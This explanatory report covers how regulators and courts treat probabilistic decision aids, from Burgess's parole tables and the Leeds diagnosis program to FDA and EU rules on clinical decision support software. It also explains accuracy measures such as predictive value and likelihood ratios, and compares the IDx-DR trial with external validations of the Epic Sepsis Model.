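# How Regulators and Courts Have Treated Probabilistic Decision Aids in Professional Practice

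## What probabilistic decision aids are and which areas of law apply to them

A probabilistic decision aid gives a professional a score, probability, ranking or recommendation that its makers expect to be wrong some of the time. Doctors, parole boards, judges and forensic scientists have used such tools for decades. The tools fall into three types. Clinical decision support software gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. A risk-assessment instrument uses a score to place a person in a group with a known rate of some future event, such as rearrest. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly a DNA mixture (a sample holding DNA from more than one person) supports the claim that a given person contributed to it.

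Courts and legislatures developed most of the law that now governs probabilistic decision aids to deal with medical instruments, expert witnesses, careless professionals, and defective goods. Much of the difficulty in applying it comes from fitting a tool with a known error rate into rules that predate it.

### An early tool from each family

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published his parole prediction tables in 1928, when parole boards relied mostly on a brief interview with each prisoner. He sorted the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons by 21 items, including type of offense, number of associates and nationality. A man earned one point for each item on which his category had a lower violation rate than parolees overall. Among men with 16 or more points, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points. Schuessler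 (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, likened the method to that of a life insurance statistician, who estimates a person's risk from the past experience of similar people. Laune, in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*, reported that Illinois had hired sociologists to apply the method to every male prisoner of the state penitentiary who came before the parole board. By the mid-1950s no other state had done the same.

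The best-known early medical example is a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, which surgeons and computer scientists in Leeds, England, spent most of 1971 testing. The problem suited a computer because it was common on surgical wards and had few likely causes. Seven diagnoses covered more than 97% of the 304 patients in the study. The researchers entered the findings that a registrar (a mid-level hospital doctor) had recorded on first seeing the patient, and the program gave each diagnosis a probability. The treating doctors did not see the output. The program's top-ranked diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw the patient. If anything, the comparison favored the clinicians, because the senior doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

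Later results were mixed. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied the system in eight centers with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Initial diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.6% before installation to 65.3% after it, and the rate of operations that found nothing to treat fell by almost half. But Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program of the same type on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in only 48% to 59% of cases, while the doctors were right in 65%, and Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role. Both findings can be true because Adams and colleagues compared doctors before and after the system arrived. Some of the gain may have come from other changes at the same time, such as more careful recording of symptoms, rather than from the program's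 probabilities.

Forensic software was the last of these aids to appear. When a stain holds DNA from several people, their genetic markers overlap, and when the amount of DNA is tiny, some markers go undetected. Older methods treated a person's genetic profile as either present in the mixture or absent, an approach that fails when markers are missing. The newer programs weight each combination of profiles that could have produced the laboratory's readings. According to *History of DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, 2024), Britain's Forensic Science Service proposed using computer programs for this in the late 1990s, while the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics was developing the software that became TrueAllele. New York City's medical examiner began using its own Forensic Statistical Tool in casework in April 2011. Laboratories across Australia and New Zealand adopted another program, STRmix,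 in late 2012, and American laboratories began adopting it in 2014.

These tools differ technically, but each produces an output that is right at some rate and leaves the formal decision to a professional. The designers of the Leeds program compared it to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard, and asked only that the doctor understand that the computer was not infallible. In Illinois, the parole board still voted. In DNA cases, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) write in *DNA Mixture Interpretation* that the final decision about whose DNA is in a sample belongs to the trier of fact, meaning the jury or, in a trial without one, the judge. Having this authority does not establish how freely people exercise it once they have seen a number.

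### How to measure a tool that is sometimes wrong

For a test that flags some people as having a condition and clears the rest, **sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and **specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. A doctor or parole board wants to know how likely a flagged person is to have the condition, which sensitivity and specificity alone do not show. That likelihood is the **positive predictive value**, the share of flagged people who have, or go on to have, the predicted condition. It depends heavily on the **base rate**, which is how common the condition is in the group where the professional uses the tool.

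Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of people have the condition. Of 1,000 people, 10 have it, and the test flags nine of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 people who don't have it. So 108 people test positive, and nine of them, or about 8%, have the condition.

The table below gives the formulas, where TP and FP are true and false positives (people the tool flags rightly and wrongly), and TN and FN are true and false negatives. The last column applies them to the Burgess table that Schuessler reprints, which covers 1,000 men, and treats a score of six points or fewer as a prediction that the man will break parole.

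| Measure | Formula | Test at a 1% base rate | Burgess table, six points or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 1% | 28.5% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 27% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 8% | 69% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 9 | 5.6 |

The last row needs explaining. A **likelihood ratio** is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. It measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone who already holds a view, and the rule for moving is short:

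posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies them by 9, which gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. This is one chance in twelve, the same 8% found earlier. The parole table gives weaker evidence, since a positive result multiplies the odds by 5.6 rather than 9, but its positive predictions are right far more often because more than a quarter of the men in it broke parole.

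Forensic software reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court. This invites the prosecutor's fallacy, the well-known mistake of confusing the probability of the evidence given a claim with the probability of the claim given the evidence. Butler and colleagues repeat the standard illustration that a cow will have four legs, but an animal with four legs need not be a cow. If the other evidence in a case leaves ten million people equally likely to be the source of a stain, even a likelihood ratio of one million raises the odds on the suspect only from about 1 to 10 million to about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

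The likelihood ratio also depends on the analyst's assumptions. Butler and colleagues describe a two-marker DNA profile with a ratio of 4,143 when the analyst assumed that the victim was a contributor, and 8 when the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother. They conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. Some statisticians, including Iyer, go further and argue that the ratio expresses one person's judgment and that jurors cannot simply adopt an expert's figure. Others answer that the expert is only advising and that jurors may accept, adapt or reject the number.

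Overall accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor guide when the condition is rare. In the 1% example, the test is right for about 90% of people, but a rule that flagged nobody would be right for about 99%. Parole researchers encountered this problem early. Schuessler describes an index that the sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan devised to compare a table's errors with those made by using the overall rate to make the same prediction for everyone. Across 22 published tables, the average reduction in error was only 16%. Burgess's table gives a similar reduction, from 285 errors per 1,000 men when predicting that nobody would violate parole to 243 when flagging those with six points or fewer.

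A tool's performance also depends on the cut-off the user chooses. If the parole board flags everyone with nine points or fewer, sensitivity rises from 27% to 71%, but specificity drops from 95% to 73%. The **area under the curve** (AUC) summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity), and the area beneath it equals the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen person with the condition as riskier than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Burgess's table has an AUC of about 0.79, but this overstates its performance because it was calculated on the same men whose records he used to build the table. So a tool can rank people fairly well and still make almost as many errors as a guess that is the same for everyone. Schuessler's explanation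 is that most parole candidates had middling scores, where the violation rate was close to the average.

**Calibration** is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it puts at 30% should turn out to have the condition. A tool can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated, and calibration can decay quickly. When the sociologist Michael Hakeem checked Illinois's 1938 table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, the observed violation rates were consistently lower than the predicted ones, by about 13 percent on average. Ohlin found the same drift among 8,013 parolees and worked out a way to adjust the table every year. The remedy for both poor ranking and poor calibration is **validation**, which means testing a tool on cases with known answers that resemble the cases in which professionals will use it. The Leeds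 program's very good results on patients in Leeds, for example, did not establish that it would work as well elsewhere.

### The law that meets these tools

In the United States, five bodies of law matter most.

Device regulation controls what a company may sell for medical use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that a medical device is safe and effective before it reaches the market. Software can count as a device, but Congress has excluded some decision support software from the definition. According to the FDA, one condition for this exclusion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

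The law of admissibility decides which expert evidence a jury may hear. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to admit testimony based on a blood-pressure lie detector because the technique had not won "general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges the broader task of deciding whether a method is reliable, considering whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among scientists. Some states still use Frye. Federal courts now apply Evidence Rule 702. As amended in 2023, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires the party offering an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable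 application of those methods to the case. The rule concerns witnesses, and Furman (2026) notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that it does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output with no expert to vouch for it.

The due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar federal and state authorities from taking a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure, which usually includes notice of the evidence and a real chance to answer it. The clauses bind sentencing courts and parole boards but not private hospitals. Defendants have invoked them against risk scores, as in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin sentencing case.

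Negligence law compensates people injured by someone else's carelessness. A professional is negligent if they owe a person a duty, fall short of the standard of care (the conduct expected of a reasonable professional), and harm that person as a result. A doctor using a decision aid may fall short by following a score that a careful colleague would have questioned, or by dismissing one that a careful colleague would have acted on.

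Under product liability law, manufacturers and sellers are liable for injuries caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness. A product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

These bodies of law apply at different stages of a tool's development and use. Before a company sells a clinical tool, a regulator decides whether it is a medical device, and someone must decide how much testing is enough, both before the sale and after hospitals start using it. If a tool's output reaches a courtroom, a judge decides whether to admit it and whether the person it concerns may inspect how the tool works. A further question is how much weight the output may carry in the decision. Professionals choose, case by case, whether to follow the tool. When someone is harmed, a court may have to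 decide whether using or ignoring the tool was negligent, and how the professional, institution and developer should divide the damages. The same questions arise when professionals rely on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which were not built for any single task.

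## Deciding whether a clinical tool is a regulated medical device

Before a company sells a clinical tool, it needs to know whether the tool is legally a medical device. In the United States, a device maker must meet the FDA's requirements for the product's risk class (Class I is low risk, Class II moderate and Class III high). Makers of moderate-risk and high-risk devices usually have to give the agency evidence before the first sale. A company does not have to submit this evidence if its software falls outside the legal definition of a device.

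Since 1987, whether clinical software is regulated as a medical device in the United States has depended largely on whether a clinician can check its output before it affects a patient. That check matters much less in European law, where regulation depends on what the software is for and how much harm a wrong output could do.

### From "competent human intervention" to the Cures Act

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA authority over products for diagnosing, treating or managing disease. In 1987 the agency published a draft policy on computer products. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) lists four groups the policy would exempt: general-purpose articles, products that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice, products for teaching and non-clinical research, and products that allowed for competent human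 intervention.

Decision aids fell into the last group. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the FDA's condition of "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". The FDA reasoned that a clinician could use judgment and experience to check and interpret the output. The Leeds program for abdominal pain, which left the diagnosis to the doctor, would have fit this exception easily.

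The FDA restated the policy in a second draft in November 1989 and never issued a final version, but according to Watson and colleagues, the draft guided the agency's practice for almost 20 years. *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) announced a workshop by the FDA and the National Library of Medicine on how to define medical software devices and sort them by risk, but the 1989 draft stayed in place. In January 2005 the FDA (2005) listed the draft among its withdrawn guidance documents. The agency later explained that medical software had become too widespread and varied for a single overarching policy to be practical. The law firm Fish & Richardson wrote in *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'* (2011) that the withdrawal left industry "somewhat in the dark" about when software counted as a device.

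Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, removed several categories of software from the legal definition of a device, including decision support that meets all four of the section's criteria. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can return an excluded software function to regulation, after notice and a period for comment, if the Secretary finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

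### The four criteria

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an FDA guidance document with dozens of examples, explains how the agency reads the criteria. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may argue for a different reading of the statute, but few companies will want to do so in an enforcement case.

Under the first criterion, the software must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. A program that lists follow-up options based on a patient's age, sex and a radiologist's written finding of low bone density meets this criterion, because a person has already read the image. A program that analyzes a brain scan to determine whether a stroke was caused by a blockage or by bleeding does not meet it.

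The harder cases depend on how often someone takes a measurement. The FDA treats one laboratory glucose result as medical information and the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate appointments generally do not form a pattern, but hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings do, even if the software takes them from the patient's record rather than from the monitor.

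The second criterion requires the software to work with medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as practice guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A program passes if it flags low potassium when a clinician prescribes the heart drug digoxin, which is riskier for patients with low potassium. At a public briefing in March 2026, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff gave the example of a program that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis. It fails the criterion if it relies on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

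The third criterion requires the software to support or make recommendations to a health care professional about a decision. A program that takes a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments meets this criterion. An insulin dose calculator for people with diabetes does not, because its users are patients. The FDA also reads the criterion as excluding software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, on the view that such software directs the clinician's judgment instead of informing it. Most of the dispute over the 2022 guidance concerned this reading.

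### What independent review requires

The fourth criterion is the successor to "competent human intervention". The maker must intend the software to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient. The criterion covers what the design allows, not whether clinicians actually carry out the review.

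Two of the FDA's example programs differ mainly in how much they disclose. The first ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for patients with the same diagnosis and demographics. It shows the clinician how the developer chose the studies, the full reports with a short summary of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking, and which studies best match the patient. The FDA does not count this program as a device. The second ranks depression treatments using the same kinds of database and patient information. The FDA counts it as a device because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

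A third example involves a statistical model. The program recommends follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labeling states the software's purpose, intended users and patient population, the decision is not urgent, and the developer reports a summary of performance. The program still fails because the clinician cannot learn three things:

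- which items in the patient's record the program used;
- whether the developer tested the program on different cases from those used to build it, and how those cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups;
- which variables most influenced the recommendation for this patient.

The FDA recommends that developers supply all of this information in plain language, along with the results of clinical validation and a notice of any missing or unexpected input data. The recommendation applies regardless of how complex the software is or whether the method is proprietary. Developers may use another approach if it also allows independent review.

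The meaning of "review" has changed. In its first draft guidance after the Cures Act, the FDA wrote that the user "should be able to reach the same recommendation on his or her own". A doctor can do this with a treatment guideline, but not with a model that combines hundreds of variables. *Genetic database software as medical devices* cites the commentators Senger and O'Leary, who argue that increasingly inscrutable algorithms are "eroding" the exception because reviewers cannot meaningfully second-guess the results.

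The current guidance requires less. A clinician must be able to understand the general method, judge whether the test population resembles their own patients, and see how the software applied its logic to the patient. This information is useful because base rates differ between patient groups, but it mainly helps the clinician decide whether to trust the tool in general. A doctor who reads that a model performed well on similar patients still cannot work out whether a risk estimate of 14% is right for a particular patient.

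The FDA takes the position that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It supports this by citing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgment or the evidence contradicts it, which it expects to grow under time pressure. At the March 2026 briefing, FDA staff said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that an alert can qualify for the exclusion if it leaves enough time to consider its basis. They had no specific recommendation on what usability evidence would prove that clinicians can review a tool's basis. They said that software built on large language models may also qualify if it lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendations.

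### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022 and replaced it on January 6, 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The statute had not changed, and the FDA kept most of its earlier interpretation.

The largest change concerns single recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one selected answer instead of a list of options was a device. Critics objected that clinical guidelines sometimes point to one best course. According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), they argued that the policy forced developers to add artificial options to their tools. The FDA had relied heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the statute, and Covington says many people thought this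 went beyond what Congress intended.

In 2026 the FDA kept its interpretation that a program giving one specific output fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other three criteria, the agency "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning that it chooses not to enforce requirements that legally apply. The program remains a device, but its maker can sell it without FDA review for as long as the policy lasts.

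The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, says the change allows single-recommendation software to count as non-device software, but the FDA's text does not go that far. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) describe the change more accurately in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They note that the result for developers is the same for now, but the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion. They could not see why the agency had not simply broadened its interpretation of the third criterion.

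One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. If the program also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it fails the first criterion and the FDA will regulate it. The agency does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers must judge when a single answer is justified.

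The most important change for probabilistic decision aids is in how the FDA treats risk scores. In 2022 the FDA wrote that software that gives "a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" provides a specific output and so fails the third criterion. Under this reading, almost any score that predicts a named disease would have been a device. The 2026 guidance omits the sentence and gives examples of scores that the FDA does not intend to regulate. One predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and another estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

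Small changes to a score can bring it back under regulation. The FDA will regulate the cardiovascular score if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation, or if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance does not say how long the prediction period must be to avoid regulation. At the briefing two months later, FDA staff said only that some software that predicts harm within 24 hours might still avoid it.

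In 2022 the FDA treated time-critical use as a reason for software to fail the third criterion, and critics replied that the statute does not mention urgency there. In 2026 the FDA moved this point to the fourth criterion, where it fits the text better because a clinician without time cannot review the basis for a recommendation. Covington concludes that the overall approach is unchanged. However, the move excludes software for urgent decisions from the new enforcement discretion, which covers software that fails only the third criterion.

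The FDA made these changes without first inviting public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual because the revisions were more than minor changes to policy and statutory interpretation. The agency reissued the guidance on January 29 to correct two pages, and recorded the revisions under its "Level 2" procedures, which FDA regulations reserve for existing practices and minor changes. Anyone may send comments at any time, but the FDA might not act on them until it next revises the document. Without a comment period, the FDA received no formal objections or evidence on where to draw the new lines, such as how far ahead a risk score must look.

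### The European choice

In the European Union, whether a clinician can check the output has much less influence on a tool's status than in the United States. In *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16), decided in 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered prescribing software that uses a patient's own data to identify contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, a kind of tool that American law readily exempts. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* reports that, under the ruling, such software may be a medical device and the decisive criterion is its intended purpose.

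The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017. It was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed this by a year (Van Laere, Muylle and Cornu, 2021, *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices*). Regulators first ask whether the software is a device. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, in guidance it revised in June 2025, sets out three questions for deciding this: whether the software does more than store or transmit data, whether its maker intends it to benefit individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose.

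If the software is a device, Rule 11 of the regulation sets its risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into Class IIa by default. It rises to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From Class IIa upward, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The European Commission has proposed revising Rule 11, so these classes may change.

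The table classifies three common tools under both systems. The American classifications come from the FDA's examples, and the European ones come from applying *Snitem* and the wording of Rule 11.

| Tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert that uses the patient's record | Not a device, if the clinician can review its basis | Device, Class IIa or higher |
| Sepsis score that triggers an alarm | Device | Device, Class IIb or III |
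| Software that reads medical images | Device | Device, Class IIa or higher |

US and European rules differ only on the drug-interaction alert. The FDA does not treat it as a medical device if it draws on current drug labeling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources, because a clinician who doubts the alert can look up the label. In Europe it is a device because it has a medical purpose for an individual patient, even if the clinician can check the label.

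Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. A score that warns of it fails two American criteria for exemption from device regulation, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and the clinician must act on it quickly. The FDA already held this position in 2022, when it surprised some hospitals' suppliers. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*, such tools had previously been in a gray area, and the health record companies Epic Systems and Cerner both had sepsis tools in use that the FDA had not cleared. The Cures Act had been law for almost six years before the agency's final guidance settled the status of these scores. In Europe, a tool's regulatory class depends on the harm that a missed or false warning could cause, which for sepsis includes death.

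Software that analyzes medical images fails the first American criterion for exemption from device regulation, so it is a device even if it offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses. In Europe, a program's risk class depends on the condition it looks for, so one that looks for strokes should rank above one that looks for minor skin complaints.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that European regulators use the maker's stated purpose to separate software that informs a decision from software that drives it, while the software's real influence depends on how people behave. The American fourth criterion has the same weakness because it also relies on the maker's intent.

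### Where the line should fall

Advocates of lighter regulation, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, say that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions to the four criteria Congress listed in the statute. They also say that these conditions held back useful software without making patients safer. For example, a doctor gains nothing from a list of three treatments if the developer added two of them only to avoid regulation.

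Supporters of lighter regulation also question the evidence for strict rules. Cooley notes that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their practice and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by an aerospace engineering institute. This is a fair criticism of the FDA's justification, but it does not show that the concern is wrong. Gonzalez and Newberger write that the FDA's 2022 disclosure demands seemed almost impossible to meet, and that developers could not tell how much they could explain without giving away proprietary methods. They welcome the FDA's acceptance of more general descriptions in its 2026 guidance.

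The case for a strict boundary starts from the harm a wrong answer can do. According to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory specialists, Commissioner Scott Gottlieb said when the FDA published its 2017 draft guidance that the agency would keep overseeing software that diagnoses meningitis from spinal fluid data, because inaccurate information could seriously harm patients. Watson and colleagues, who worked for the digital treatment company Pear Therapeutics and the drug maker Sanofi, also want the FDA to keep enforcing the boundary. Their employers had an interest in this, since Pear sold FDA-reviewed software that would have to compete with unreviewed products. Gonzalez and Newberger advise companies that the FDA regulates, so they have less obvious reason to want strictness. They still ask whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety in 2026, and warn that risk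 scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

The abdominal pain program that Sutton tested in Scotland did far worse than the one in Leeds. A surgeon could have understood exactly how the program worked and still been unable to predict this difference, which only testing on local patients revealed.

Light regulation suits drug-interaction alerts and guideline lookups, where a clinician can open the source and check the answer. It suits statistical risk scores less well, because the clinician cannot check a score this way and must rely on someone having tested it on similar patients. Yet the FDA's main concession in 2026 was on risk scores for non-urgent decisions. The agency expects developers to make up for the lack of review by disclosing their validation results, but its guidance is not binding, and it does not check the results before the software reaches patients.

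## Testing medical tools before and after they enter use

A hospital may learn how well a clinical tool works only after installing it, unless the FDA requires a test first. IDx-DR, which analyzes photographs of the retina, had to pass a trial that the FDA helped design. Hundreds of American hospitals had the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers published a test of it.

### IDx-DR: a trial with targets fixed in advance

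Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. The IDx-DR software lets primary care offices do the screening. A staff member photographs both eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. No clinician interprets the images, so nobody in the office is likely to catch a wrong answer.

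*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of software that detects diabetic retinopathy. Between January and July 2017, 10 primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff at the practices, who had never photographed an eye, ran the system after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider and more detailed images with a different camera. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded those images by majority vote, without knowing the software's results.

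IDx, which made the software, paid for the trial, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, helped design it. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began, held the results in escrow and kept IDx out of the system until the data were final.

The protocol set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software flagged 173 of the 198 participants who had more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The figures the researchers report first, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that corrects the specificity for a change in recruitment. Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases.

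The formal test showed only that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the 85% target. Another 40 participants had no expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

Of the 238 people the software flagged, 173 had the disease, a positive predictive value of 73%. The extra recruitment raised this figure, because 24% of participants overall had the disease, compared with about 19% of the 500 analyzed participants whom the practices enrolled in the ordinary way. At the 19% rate, and with the corrected sensitivity and specificity, about 69% of flagged patients would have the disease. A false alarm does the patient little harm, because it leads to an eye exam that guidelines recommend anyway.

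An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and his co-authors attribute the lower sensitivity in clinics partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff, and partly to a stricter reference standard that covered more of the retina. A laboratory test alone would have overstated how many cases the tool finds in a clinic. The tool still compares well with eye doctors, who found between 33% and 73% of cases in earlier studies that used the same grading scale.

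The FDA authorized IDx-DR on April 11, 2018, as the first diagnostic AI system that needs no clinician to interpret the image. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's decision summary, which sets conditions for later products of the same type. Makers must test performance under the expected conditions of use, supply a training program and report confidence intervals on the label. They must also write a protocol that defines the level of software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change at that level to IDx-DR requires a new submission to the FDA. The authorization covers images from only one model of camera.

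### The Epic Sepsis Model: installed first, tested later

In 2018 the health record company Epic Systems released a sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using data already in the record. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of six or more, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33%. It identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

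The same counts give the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that were right. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalizations (rounded to 7% in the study), or about 66 in every 1,000. The model flagged 33% of those 66, or 22, and 17% of the other 934, or about 159. Of its 181 alerts, 22, or 12%, were right. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by only 1.9. The low base rate explains only part of this poor result. A test with IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity, applied to the same patients, would have been right in about 37% of its alerts.

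Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why his team's figures differed from Epic's. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The two analyses measured different things, and a hospital that wants an early warning needs the Michigan measure.

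Later work at Michigan supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Jenna Wiens, who suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who orders a blood culture has already thought of sepsis, so a model that uses such orders can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

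Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning needed before use. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an Epic spokesperson said that the threshold suited a rapid response team wanting to "cast a wide net", and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see its formula and accuracy data. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of its system was associated with 4 percent lower sepsis mortality.

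A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases and would not have improved the poor area under the curve. Showing customers the formula did not give outsiders a way to check the accuracy claims.

Other hospitals got widely different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published external results ranging from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83 (good). Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

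Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. The table compares its results at two of the sites with the earlier results. For version 2, the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases.

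| | IDx-DR trial | Epic version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Epic version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Epic version 2, MetroHealth, Cleveland, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 24% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 83% | 83% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 73% | 12% | 13% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 8.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | about 14 |

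The two Michigan columns are only roughly comparable because they use different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan, an alert from version 2 is nearly twice as strong as evidence of sepsis as one from version 1, but the share of alerts that are correct is almost the same because the base rate is lower. In Cleveland, an alert is strong evidence of sepsis, but four out of five alerts are still false.

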